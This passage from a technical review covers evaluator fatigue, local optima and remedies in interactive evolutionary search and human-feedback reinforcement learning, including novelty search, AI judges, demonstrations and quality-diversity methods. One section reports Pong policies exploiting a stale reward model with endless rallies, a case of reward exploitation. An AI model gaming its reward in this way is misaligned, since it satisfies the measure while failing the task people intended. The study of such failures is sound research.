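Picbreeder therefore shows that a long series of small human choices can continue without stalling, but not that people avoid being misled by deceptive landscapes when they repeatedly choose the slightly better of two behaviours by a fixed standard. Woolley and Stanley also cite novelty search, which rewards behaviour for being new. It solved some deceptive mazes more often than a search that rewarded progress toward the goal. This is further evidence against following progress in such cases, but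 again no person judged the behaviour.

### Identical pictures with different prospects

Later work showed that a search guided by resemblance can reach the Skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues trained a network on the finished picture with gradient descent, which uses the error at each pixel to adjust every weight. The result looked the same as the original. This method gets far more information than a single score per picture or a judgment of which of two pictures is better. It still failed on the irregular networks that NEAT had produced, and succeeded only after Kumar and colleagues converted the network's structure into regular layers. How deceptive a target is therefore depends on the search method and the network's design as well as on the target itself.

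The two networks produced the same picture but responded very differently to small changes in their weights. In the Picbreeder network, adjusting one weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink while leaving the rest intact. In the copy, adjusting a weight usually distorted the whole picture and destroyed its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the features appeared. The Picbreeder lineage became symmetrical between generations 20 and 36, long before it looked like a skull, and later features built on that symmetry. Gradient descent trained the copy to match the finished picture from the start, and the copy handled the two sides separately.

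This is a serious problem for asking evaluators about promise. Someone who sees only the two pictures has to call them equal, even though one network is a much better start for further breeding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that visitors chose symmetrical patterns early partly because they sensed the patterns' potential, but also point out that people find symmetry attractive. The visitors may therefore have picked good stepping stones while judging only how the pictures looked.

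Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that such networks also retain more of what they have learned. They repeatedly trained networks on only part of a pattern, first toward a variation and then back to the original. The untrained part deteriorated much less in the Picbreeder networks than in ordinary ones, but the variation had to suit the network's structure and could not be too large. In a simpler test, they hand-built a network that drew a symmetrical V and could in principle draw one with any slope. Training it toward a very different slope broke the symmetry. Small steps can therefore protect a structure that makes later improvements possible.

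Human selection may not be the only way to get a well-organised network. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw a target picture and a second to compress the first network's internal activity. They also trained the first network to make that activity easy to compress. With this extra training, gradient descent produced visibly more regular internal patterns on a Picbreeder butterfly. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find solutions built from reusable parts without the extra training, but only for a narrow range of network depths and connection densities. Letting people breed from these networks would test more directly whether the networks are good stepping stones.

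### Models in place of the visitors

Earle and colleagues reran Picbreeder with vision-language models making the choices, which gives some idea of what happens when the evaluators' tastes vary less. Each experiment had 2,000 sessions, usually of 20 generations. The models often published dozens of near-copies of the same picture and kept starting from a few favourites. They also moved in smaller steps than people had. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and finally a car, while a model's went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car.

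The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the experimenters instructed the models to breed pictures that resembled familiar objects, while human visitors could breed whatever they liked. But the experimenters could change one condition at a time, which nobody could do with the original site.

They first replaced some of the models' choices with random ones. They measured variety by having another model caption the pictures and calculating how widely the captions differed in meaning. Replacing a quarter of the choices raised this measure from 0.696 to 0.717, compared with 0.730 for the human collection, and the pictures covered a list of common objects about as well as before. When all the choices within sessions were random, variety fell back to 0.700 and fewer objects were recognisable. Randomness therefore helped only in moderation, as the evaluator's mistakes did in the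 earlier calculation.

Memory also affected variety. Without any record of earlier steps, the models published many duplicates, and variety dropped to 0.632. Showing them only the previous step restored it to 0.696. Longer records did not reliably help. When shown the last ten steps, the models in several runs produced many nearly identical soda cans.

Earle and colleagues also gave the models different personalities, such as a preference for a particular colour or a habit of starting over. With ten personalities, each tended to stay with its own kind of picture. With 1,000, a model rarely found its favourite kind among the available pictures, so it had to start from something others had made, as visitors to the original site often did. Variety rose to 0.734, slightly above the human figure, but 10 to 20% of the pictures in these collections were noisy patterns with no recognisable subject,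 which also counted as variety.

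## Evaluator fatigue and the number of comparisons available

The models that replaced Picbreeder's visitors could keep choosing pictures for as long as the program ran. People get tired or bored, so their searches are much shorter and may end well before a policy reaches a local optimum.

### How much one person can judge

The number of evaluations a user can make depends on the size of each generation as well as Takagi's limit of 10 to 20 generations. Each generation has to be small because the user needs to see all the candidates on one screen or, for sounds, remember them. Pallez, Collard and colleagues, in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to Minimize User Fatigue in IEC*, describe about 20 candidates and 20 generations as typical, which makes about 400 evaluations. With 12 candidates per generation, the total falls to 240.

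Automated searches are far larger than those that rely on human evaluators. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues note in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets* that genetic algorithms, which breed candidates by mutation and recombination, usually need large populations and hundreds of generations. A population of 100 that runs for 300 generations takes 30,000 evaluations.

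Viewing 240 candidates is not enough for many of the problems in earlier sections. If a better plan requires three particular changes among 20 features, 240 random candidates have only about a 5% chance of including it, even at the best mutation rate. The user's picks alone also contain too little information to single out one version of a behaviour with 100 yes-or-no features. There are about 10³⁰ such versions, but picking one of 12 candidates 20 times can turn out in only about 4 × 10²¹ ways.

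Takagi is more optimistic because evolutionary search improves quickly at first and users are often satisfied with any result in a fairly wide area. In one study from the survey, people adjusted the lighting of a computer-generated scene either by hand or by interactive evolution. Evolution helped those with little or no experience but made no significant difference for experienced designers, who already knew what to change.

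### Losing variety by chance

Small populations lose variety even when the user's choices are random, an effect biologists call genetic drift. Suppose each of N candidates in a new generation inherits a given feature from a randomly chosen parent. The chance that two candidates differ in that feature falls to 1 − 1/N of its previous value each generation. After 20 generations, about 12% of the original variety is left in a population of 10, compared with 82% in a population of 100. Mutation restores some of the variety, but a useful feature that has disappeared may not come back before the user gives up.

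Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, observed a loss of genetic diversity in populations of 30 simulated soft robots. A vision-language model compared two robots at a time and chose the one that moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or in some other specified way. When the researchers replaced its choices with random ones, the average number of genetic differences between robots still fell steadily, to 33.9 after 50 generations. With the model choosing, it fell below 20.

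Selection is meant to reduce variety by removing the worse candidates, but in a small population it can also remove features that would have become useful later. Recombination then has few features left to combine, so the search may settle on a mediocre behaviour.

### Tired and shifting judgments

Miyazaki and colleagues also had nine students make the choices. Each student made 600 choices, 30 in each of 20 generations. They generally found the task interesting, but most felt burdened by the repetition, and they tended to be more tired and less able to concentrate afterwards. For two of the three words tested, the populations converged somewhat more slowly and erratically than under the model. Less consistent choices could explain this, but three runs per word are too few to be sure.

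Better measurements come from people who label text. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, and the typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine.

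This looks like fatigue, although most of the speeding up happened before agreement dropped, and tweets that people labelled quickly caused no more disagreement than others. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last person's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches had longer gaps, probably because the annotators were students with deadlines and exams. Their standards may have shifted between sessions, and some of those who labelled a tweet within the same minute may have been working side by side. The experiment therefore shows a large decline in agreement, but not how much of it was due to tiredness.

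People also change their minds without a long session in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of language-model answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had originally called it "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". If we ignore ties and assume independent errors, we would expect 58.6% if each judgment matched a stable preference about 71% of the time.

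Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' preferences in the same direction, a bias that averaging would not remove. Public datasets usually lack the records of breaks, workload and time on task needed to test this.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists fatigue among the influences on preference labels and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch changes over time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels express a stable preference while others express none, and that developers still lack tools to tell them apart. An audit could at least repeat some early comparisons late in training. If the answers have changed, a plateau may be due to the evaluators rather than the policy.

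### Stopping at "good enough"

The user decides when an interactive search ends. According to the patent document *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, most people tire long before the search reaches the best result it could. They may also accept a result they would have rejected at the start, because another generation no longer seems worth the effort.

Evaluator fatigue can look the same as success. Pallez and colleagues propose detecting fatigue by measuring how long users look at each generation, but acknowledge that a shorter look could also mean the user is close to a very good solution. Asking the user to compare the final candidate with a few very different ones would be more informative than viewing time alone.

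### Making each judgment easier

One of the simplest remedies for evaluator fatigue is a coarser rating scale. Takagi points out that people can't reliably distinguish 62 from 63 points out of 100, and that trying to is tiring. In user tests, a scale with five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue. Rounding discards information, but in simulations it noticeably slowed the search only after tens or hundreds of generations, which few users reach.

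Comparing two candidates at a time is easier still. A knockout tournament among n candidates takes n − 1 comparisons, but reliably identifies only the winner. Quiroz and colleagues describe a study of hearing-aid fitting in which users needed about as many generations with paired comparisons as with ordinary interactive evolution, but found the comparisons easier.

Other methods try to avoid explicit ratings. Gong, Yao and Yuan's *Interactive Genetic Algorithms with Individual Fitness Not Assigned by Human* uses the time a person takes to choose a candidate. Pallez and colleagues propose tracking the user's eyes, on the assumption that people look longer at what they like, though people may also stare at something because it is odd. They expected eye tracking to at least double the number of generations, but they simulated the eye tracker with a mouse and reported no quantitative results.

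Users can save more effort by telling the computer what to keep. In a system for assembling pictures of faces, they could freeze a feature that already looked right, so that mutation and recombination no longer changed it. Takagi reports that each step took 30% longer, but the search as a whole was faster and the faces were significantly closer to the target. This works because each frozen feature leaves fewer dimensions to search. Freezing a feature could also create a local optimum, for example if a nose only looked right with the old mouth.

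### Judging a few candidates out of many

Quiroz and colleagues keep a population of 100 but show the user only nine candidates, and the user picks the best. The computer then scores all the others by their similarity to that pick. They tested this on strings of 100 zeros and ones, where the value of a string is its number of ones. A simulated user made 20 picks in each run.

With one generation per pick, the best strings averaged 70 ones, against about 50 in a random string. A conventional search with ten candidates did equally well but needed 200 ratings instead of 20 picks, so Quiroz and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in feedback. However, the evaluator still has to look at nine candidates for each pick, or 180 in total, which is almost as many as in the conventional search. Picking one favourite is easier than rating every candidate, but probably not ten times easier.

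The larger benefit came from letting the computer breed candidates for several generations between picks. The table gives the average number of ones after 20 picks, when the computer showed either the nine candidates it scored highest or nine candidates chosen at random. In the last two rows, random errors in the user's perception had a standard deviation of 5 ones.

| Generations per pick | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
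|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored nine, no errors | 70.0 | 73.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 74.6 |
| Random nine, no errors | 65.9 | 72.0 | 77.2 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Highest-scored nine, large errors | 61.1 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Random nine, large errors | 61.5 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 61.8 | 63.6 |

The longer the computer works alone, the more similar the population becomes to the last pick. Showing random candidates then works better than showing the top nine, which are nearly alike. When errors are large, most of the benefit disappears because the computer spends many generations following a poor choice.

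These strings form a landscape with a single hill, so the experiment can't show whether the method escapes local optima. The scoring formula suggests it would struggle. If the user picks a string with 57 ones, the perfect string differs from it in 43 places and so scores 57 out of 100. A worse string, with ten of the 57 ones changed to zeros, scores 90. The computer can't identify a much better candidate until the user happens to see it.

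Real users seem to tolerate this kind of division of labour. *Evolving machine learning workflows through interactive AutoML* (2024) reports a study in which participants could intervene up to ten times during 35 generations. Four out of five intervened more than five times, and 65% completed all the generations. Fatigue did not seem to be a pressing problem, but ten interventions are far fewer than the 600 choices that tired the students in the robot experiment.

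Several people can also share the work. In simulations by Quiroz and colleagues, users who could adopt one another's candidates did only moderately better. A user who saw nine of their own candidates and nine from others did about as well as one who saw 18 of their own. DarwinTunes and Picbreeder spread the work over far larger groups. Sharing works best when the users want the same thing or when no particular result is required.

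How long people stay interested also depends on what they see. *From Metrics to Meaning* (2024) reports a field study in which 808 people designed simple cars. Galleries from an algorithm that deliberately collects varied designs led to more engagement and better cars than random galleries did.

### Predicting the user's ratings

A program that learns to predict ratings could judge thousands of candidates and show the user only the best. Takagi describes an early attempt that displayed candidates in order of predicted rating. The predictions worked well in simulation, but the display did not significantly reduce fatigue in a test with real users. One reason may be that people rate candidates relative to the rest of the current generation, so the same picture can get different ratings at different times.

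*Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* reports a better result for designing a tiny mechanical resonator. Four simple rules predicted users' scores correctly 77% of the time on average, which the paper equates to a 51% reduction in human effort. Four machine-learning methods did well in validation but not on the user-test data, because people scored the designs so differently.

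Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research progress survey on interactive evolutionary computation*, still regard fatigue as the main issue in designing these algorithms. Predicting a user's ratings is difficult because a search of 10 or 20 generations produces very little training data, so the search may end before the model becomes useful. They suggest starting with the model of an earlier user who gave similar ratings. This helps if the two users' tastes are similar, but can mislead the search if they are not.

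A cruder kind of prediction can help with local optima. Pei and Takagi fit a smooth surface with a single peak to the ratings collected so far, then replace the worst candidate with the one at that peak. If the real landscape has many small hills on the slope of a large one, the new candidate can skip several local optima. The search loses only its worst candidate if the best behaviour is not near the fitted peak. The method found good solutions faster on standard test functions, but according to Takagi it did not significantly reduce fatigue when people used it to draw faces.

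Of these remedies, coarse ratings have the best support. They helped real users, and Pei and Takagi treat five or seven levels as normal. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) still lists subsets, predictive models and shared work among the approaches to fatigue. It warns that predictive models give users less immediate control and can fit their latest choices too closely or too loosely. There is still little evidence from real users. *Interactive genetic algorithm for user-centered design of distributed conservation practices* (Piemonti, Babbar-Sebens and colleagues, 2017) describes a critical lack of data on how different people interact with such systems in water planning.

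### What a reward model adds

The reward model of Christiano and colleagues does the same job as these early predictors, but with much more data. They collected 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The reward model reduced the human judgment needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

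Labelling had become so cheap that it cost about as much as the computing. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated $36 for the labels at the US minimum wage and $25 for a day of training. Their contractors judged thousands of short clips according to a shared description of the task, whereas the early predictors had to learn one person's taste from a few dozen ratings. This probably explains much of the difference.

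The comparisons also have to be spread throughout training. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the beginning, and the policies performed poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, producing extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The verdicts came from the game's real score, so neither fatigue nor human error can explain the failure.

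This happened because the policy changed while the reward model did not. Early comparisons show the behaviour of an untrained policy. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that were rare or absent in those comparisons, where the reward model's predictions are little more than guesses. Training then favours any behaviour that the model overrates. In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons throughout training, but at a decreasing rate that roughly halved each time the number of training steps doubled.

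A steady labelling schedule is hard to maintain with human labour. Contractors worked at uneven rates, so many labels could come from a narrow range of situations. In one robot task, a contractor departed from the usual schedule and the policy's progress became irregular. The timing of people's work can therefore cause a dip or plateau in such a run.

The landscape of eleven behaviours shows why a reward model doesn't remove local optima. Suppose evaluators have compared only behaviours 0 to 4. The model can learn that behaviour 2 is the best of these and that value falls by 1 with each step to its right. If it extrapolates this trend, it predicts a value of −5 for behaviour 10, whose real value is 10, and the policy stays at behaviour 2.

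If the comparisons cover only behaviours 0 to 2, the same reasoning gives the opposite error. Value rises by 1.5 per step in that range, so the model predicts 7.5 for behaviour 5, whose true value is 0, and 15 for behaviour 10. A policy that follows these predictions would cross the valley, but only by luck, because the model would make the same predictions if nothing good lay on the other side. Evaluators could find out only by judging a behaviour from the far side, and a policy that stays near behaviour 2 never produces one, however many comparisons they make.

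### AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and it can make fresh comparisons instead of extrapolating from old ones. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses language models to select candidates in evolutionary searches whose goals no formula captures. In the experiments by Miyazaki and colleagues, a model on a single graphics card made roughly 37,500 comparisons across 25 runs, each in both orders so that position would not affect the choice. That would have taken more than 60 students making 600 comparisons each.

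But the model's preferences have to match people's. When the students and the model chose between the same pairs of robots in the first generation, they agreed 62% of the time on which moved more "weirdly", 56% on "solemnly" and 43% on "adorably". Guessing would give 50%, and with only 90 choices per word, the results for "solemnly" and "adorably" could be due to chance. The final robots nevertheless had broadly similar shapes and movements. Many weak preferences in the same direction can add up over 20 generations. People may also disagree with one another about what is adorable.

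Judges become more accurate when they can examine behaviour as a person would. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges operate websites, games and other applications instead of only reading their code. The judges' accuracy in predicting human preferences rose from 65.6% to 69.1%. When they used this judge as the reward for training, the resulting model's win rate was 6.7 percentage points higher than the base model's. They still needed people to compare 6,858 pairs of applications, but those comparisons now also served to check the judge.

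An accuracy of 69% would be enough for a reliable majority vote if the errors were independent, but asking the same model again doesn't make them independent. Miyazaki and colleagues set their model to choose its most probable answer every time, so repeating a question would add almost no information.

In the robot experiments, genetic variety had largely levelled off by about generation 20, even though the judge was a model that did not tire and kept choosing until generation 50. In the "adorably" runs, three ended with walking robots that had something like legs, and two with bouncing blobs. These may be separate local optima, or drift may have removed the alternatives early on. In either case, further comparisons within one of these populations would be mostly between near-copies, and a walking robot would be unlikely to appear among the blobs.

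## Candidates from novelty search and human demonstration

An evaluator who is shown only bouncing blobs cannot choose a walking robot, however carefully they compare the blobs. Rather than wait for a chance mutation to produce a walker, a computer can search for behaviour that differs from everything seen so far, or a person can demonstrate what the search has failed to find.

### Rewarding difference

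Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe how novelty search decides whether a behaviour is new. The algorithm keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. It then scores each new behaviour x by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

novelty(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

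Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, and any that score above a threshold join the archive. Selection does not depend on value, so a separate check is needed to identify good behaviours.

In the landscape of eleven behaviours, suppose the archive contains behaviours 1, 2 and 3, and k is 2. Another copy of behaviour 2 has neighbours at distances 0 and 1, so it scores 0.5. Behaviours 0 and 4 each score 1.5, even though behaviour 4 has a value of only 1. Once both are in the archive, behaviour 5 is the only new one within a single step, so the search continues through the bottom of the valley and on to behaviour 10 without large jumps or mistakes by the evaluator.

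This is easy because the eleven behaviours form a line. A neural network can vary in far more ways, but Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is often still feasible because many different networks produce the same behaviour. For example, a two-legged robot can fall over in a limited number of ways. After trying several, it can do something new only by staying upright for a while.

### The deceptive maze

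In Lehman and Stanley's best-known test, a neural network controls the turning and speed of a simulated robot in a maze. The network receives the distance to the nearest wall in six directions and the rough direction of the goal, but no map. The search has to find a network that can drive the robot to the goal, which is harder than finding a route through the maze.

The maze has dead ends close to the goal. If the score measures how close a robot finishes to the goal, a robot that drives into one of these dead ends beats one that sets off along the correct route, which first leads away from the goal. The dead end is then a local optimum, and the first part of the correct route is the valley. Novelty search instead gives high scores to robots that finish somewhere new, so a robot scores low if several others have already finished in the same dead end.

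Novelty search solved the harder of two mazes in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting robots for closeness to the goal solved it in 3 runs, and selecting them at random solved it in 4. Novelty search and selection for closeness both solved the easier maze every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for selection for closeness.

Novelty search depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them from the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by closeness to the goal succeeded in 2. A robot could now finish somewhere new by driving into the empty space in a slightly different direction, so the search no longer favoured robots that could steer around walls. Novelty search also rewards differences that don't matter, and large spaces of behaviour contain many of them.

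The results also depend on how the algorithm describes a behaviour. When it described each robot only by its distance from the goal, a robot in a dead end looked the same as one on the far side of the wall, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Recording only which of 16 grid squares the robot ended in worked much better, although it took about three times as many evaluations as recording the exact position. A rough description can be good enough if it distinguishes dead ends from the way out.

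### Letting users ask for something new

People tire quickly but can often tell which differences matter, while novelty search can produce thousands of candidates but treats every difference as equally worthwhile. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, combined the two. Users saw 12 robots at a time, each drawn as a trail through the maze. They selected the ones they liked and then chose one of three commands:

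- **Step** produced direct offspring of the selected robots by recombination and mutation.
- **Novelty** made 250 variants of the selected robots and ran novelty search in the background, normally until it had found 12 behaviours that differed enough from everything that had appeared in the session.
- **Optimize** started from the selected robots and searched automatically for ones that finished closer to the goal.

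Six people who already knew about such algorithms each solved both mazes five times. In a control experiment, five people solved each maze six times with only Step and Optimize. Woolley and Stanley also ran three fully automatic searches. One used novelty alone, another rewarded closeness to the goal, and the third rewarded robots for passing invisible markers along the correct route, which removed the incentive to enter dead ends.

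The table gives averages over 30 runs. An evaluation is one simulated drive through the maze, and users never saw most of them.

| Method | Evaluations, medium maze | User's choices, medium maze | Evaluations, hard maze | User's choices, hard maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with Novelty | 6,729 | 30.1 | 7,481 | 32.0 |
| User without Novelty | 12,741 | 148.8 | 24,447 | 1,179.5 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | – | 33,320 | – |
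| Reward for following the route | 22,594 | – | 26,954 | – |
| Reward for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | – | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded | – |

With the Novelty command, users solved the hard maze in less than seven minutes on average. They looked at about 384 robots, roughly as many as one person can judge before tiring. Without the command, they had to look at about 14,000 and generally could not finish in one sitting. Novelty shifted more of the search to the computer, which ran about 234 evaluations for each choice a user made, compared with 21 when users had only the other two commands.

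Users chose Novelty for 59% of their commands on the hard maze, Step for 29% and Optimize for 12%. They tended to use Novelty early and Optimize at the end.

A plot of where the robots finished also shows the users' influence. Far fewer ended up in the dead ends than when the search was automatic, and many finished close together at important junctions, where users were looking for a robot that could turn the corner.

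### How much of the gain came from novelty?

The users could see the whole maze, so they knew what a good solution looked like, which evaluators often don't. Woolley and Stanley reply that knowing the route is not enough. The automatic search that rewarded robots for following the route still needed 3.6 times as many evaluations as users with Novelty, and users without Novelty could also see the whole maze.

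They also argue that a route through the maze differs from a route through the space of possible networks. A robot that gets further by driving in loops may be a worse parent than one that drives smoothly but stops sooner. People notice such differences, which would be difficult to capture in a formula.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that seeing the maze explains the whole result. But the users may have needed to see the maze to choose well among the novel robots. A test in which users saw the robots' trails but not the walls or the goal would show how much seeing the maze contributed.

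The two groups of users also had different mutation settings. The Step command changed the network's weights with a strength of 0.1 for users with Novelty, but 0.8 for users without it, to match the automatic searches. Users with Novelty could therefore choose between fine adjustments and very different robots, while the others could make fine adjustments only through Optimize. Some of the gain may have come from having both small and large changes available, whether or not the large ones were selected for novelty.

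Without Novelty, the number of choices on the hard maze had a standard deviation of 1,838, which is larger than the average, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the variation. If we treat the 30 runs in each group as independent, the difference in evaluations between the two groups of users is about 3.4 standard errors on the hard maze and 2.2 on the medium one. The true uncertainty is larger because each person contributed five or six runs, and one group may have been more skilful. Novelty probably helped on the hard maze, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

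Using the method elsewhere would require substitutes for two things that the maze provides. Optimize relied on a formula for closeness to the goal. Training on human judgments is meant to work without such a formula, but a reward model could replace it. Novelty relied on a simple description of behaviour, such as the robot's final position, which would be harder to find for a conversation or a piece of music.

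### Demonstrating a solution

A user who sees that the candidates lack a useful behaviour may be able to demonstrate it. In *Avoiding local optima with user demonstrations and low-level control*, Celis, Hornby and Bongard (2013) let users do this by controlling a robot themselves. They point out that a demonstration can provide a solution that would never have appeared among the candidates if users could only state preferences. Demonstrating is more tiring than choosing, so their system stores and reuses each demonstration.

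They tested the system on a task with an obvious local optimum, in which a robot had to move and avoid an obstacle. They compared it with two automatic searches, one using a general scoring formula that could lead the robot into the local optimum and the other using a more specific formula designed to remove it. The system with demonstrations did better than most variants of both. The comparison with the second search is more impressive, because whoever wrote its formula already had to understand the local optimum, while a user giving demonstrations only has to show a way around it.

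*Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems* (Hornby and Bongard, 2015) describes similar local optima from the same research project. In one, a barrier stands between a robot and its target, and the search settles on robots that go up to the barrier and stop. In another, a robot is supposed to swing along underneath a row of rungs, but some robots swing up between the rungs and walk across the top.

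A user can steer the second search away from walking by repeatedly preferring a robot that swings correctly but soon falls off to one that walks slightly further. The user must therefore judge a robot's promise rather than its current performance. Hornby and Bongard warn that such methods often require too many preferences to be practical, so they train a model to predict the user's preferences, which reduces the work. The user can also place planks just above the rungs, so that the robot hits them when it tries to climb up. This removes the local optimum without any comparisons, but it only works if the user can change the robot's surroundings.

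A demonstration doesn't have to be very good to help. If someone demonstrates behaviour 7 to a policy at behaviour 2, the evaluator prefers the demonstration 73% of the time, by the logistic formula, and steps of 1 can then take the policy to behaviour 10. Behaviour 6 would be almost as useful, because it lies on the same slope. But its value is 2 and the incumbent's is 3, so it loses 73% of the time. An evaluator who asks only which behaviour is better now would probably discard it. It would make sense to let the computer improve a demonstration for a while before comparing it with the incumbent.

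### When people's suggestions are poor

People can also suggest the wrong candidates. Huang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *EvoRobogami* (2022) by asking 13 students with some experience of robot design to build simulated walking robots for three terrains. The students could revise each design ten times after watching it walk. Huang and colleagues then used the students' best designs as starting points for an evolutionary search.

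Two of the terrains, flat ground and a series of bumps, were fairly intuitive. The third was a valley with one vertical wall and one sloping wall, where a good robot had to be asymmetrical. The score was the distance the robot walked forward minus half the distance it strayed to the side. Each search began with 30 designs, and the table compares searches whose starting designs were all random with searches that started with 25 of the students' designs among the 30.

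| Terrain | Average score of students' designs | Final average, random start | Final average, 25 student designs and 5 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 7.40 | 6.50 | 8.09 |
| Bumps | 5.99 | 5.79 | 6.25 |
| Uneven valley | 1.24 | 6.52 | 5.83 |

The students' designs helped on the two intuitive terrains. In the valley, they made the final result worse, even after 2,000 rounds of evolution, probably because the designs, most of which were symmetrical, started the search in a poor region. On flat ground, starting with 30 student designs and no random ones also gave a lower average than the mixture of student and random designs. A few random candidates are therefore worth keeping even when people understand the problem.

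Similarly, people who correct a robot while it is learning tend to supply new behaviour in situations where the policy is stuck. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and could take control whenever they wanted. They tended to do so after the robot had made little progress for a while. These delays occurred within a single attempt and were not plateaus in training. The robot's last action before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, although earlier models often assumed that people step in when the robot makes a bad move.

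The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by estimating how long the robot would need to finish the task after it, compared with the best available action. A score of 1 is ideal, and higher scores are worse. Corrections averaged 3.16, while ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot was further from finishing at the end than at the beginning. Even so, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections.

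Supervisors also sometimes had a different plan from the one the policy eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Either plan can work, but a policy that imitates part of each may fail.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, treats corrections mainly as suggestions to explore. Actions that a person takes during a correction earn a bonus, so the policy tries similar actions more often. The ordinary reward for completing the task then determines which of them it keeps. The policy also learns by direct imitation, but this has a small weight. The bonus has less influence as people intervene less.

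The bonus must apply only to the correction, but reinforcement learning normally passes credit back to earlier actions, so it would also reward the moves that got the robot stuck and made someone intervene. Q-OIL prevents this by training two networks to predict future reward. One is trained without the bonus, and both use its predictions to estimate the reward that follows the next action.

A two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts. With a method that combined imitation of the corrections with ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot never succeeded, and training took 36 interventions instead of 17. On a second task, pouring coffee beans into a beaker, the success rates were 70% and 30%, but from only ten attempts each. In all these experiments, the algorithm received a signal when the robot completed the task. If the only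 feedback is human judgment, an evaluator has to decide whether a correction was worth keeping.

### Keeping many different solutions

A promising candidate is easy to lose if it has to beat the best behaviour found so far. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best example of each of many kinds of behaviour. The version that Huang and colleagues used, MAP-Elites, sorted robots into a grid of 400 cells by body length and variation in leg length. A new robot competed only with the one already in its cell. The computer picked parents for new robots at random from the whole grid.

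If each of the eleven behaviours has its own cell, behaviour 6 survives even though behaviour 2 is better. Behaviour 6 can then produce behaviour 7, and the search can continue to behaviour 10. The user also gets a choice of good but different solutions instead of 12 near-copies. This helps when people discover what they want by looking at the options, as designers often do.

But the search doesn't necessarily keep to what the user has chosen. Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2019), in *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity*, call this problem user selection drift. If the computer simply starts again from the selected solutions, mutation can gradually lead back to the kinds of solution that the user rejected. They measure the drift of a new solution x as:

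drift(x) = s / (s + r)

Here s is the distance from x to the nearest selected solution, and r is the distance to the nearest rejected one. Drift is 0 for a solution that matches a selected one and 1 for one that matches a rejected one. To discourage drift, they multiply the score of each solution by:

1 − w × drift(x)

A larger weight w makes the penalty stronger. Distances between long lists of numbers can become meaningless, so Hagg and colleagues first place the solutions on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar ones close together.

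They tested the penalty in a maze of three rings, where the inner ring had three exits. The search favoured short paths, whichever exit they used. After a first search, a simulated user selected all the paths that left the inner ring by one particular exit. The computer then continued the search with the penalty, restarted it from the selected paths, or did both. Each solution was a path given by seven points in one task, and in the other it was a neural network with 92 weights that steered a robot.

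| | No selection | Penalty only | Fresh start only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through the chosen exit | 33% | 58% | 65% | 72% |
| Paths through another exit | 66% | 39% | 18% | 7% |
| Robots through the chosen exit | 33% | 60% | 44% | 60% |
| Robots through another exit | 66% | 39% | 52% | 36% |

Combining the two methods worked well for paths, where moving the points slightly changes the route only slightly. It worked less well for the robots, because slightly changing a weight can make a robot leave through another exit. Hagg and colleagues suggest comparing the behaviour itself in such cases, as Pacchiano and colleagues do.

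Hagg and colleagues made the selection only once, using a fixed rule, so they did not test how well the penalty works with real users or after a series of choices.
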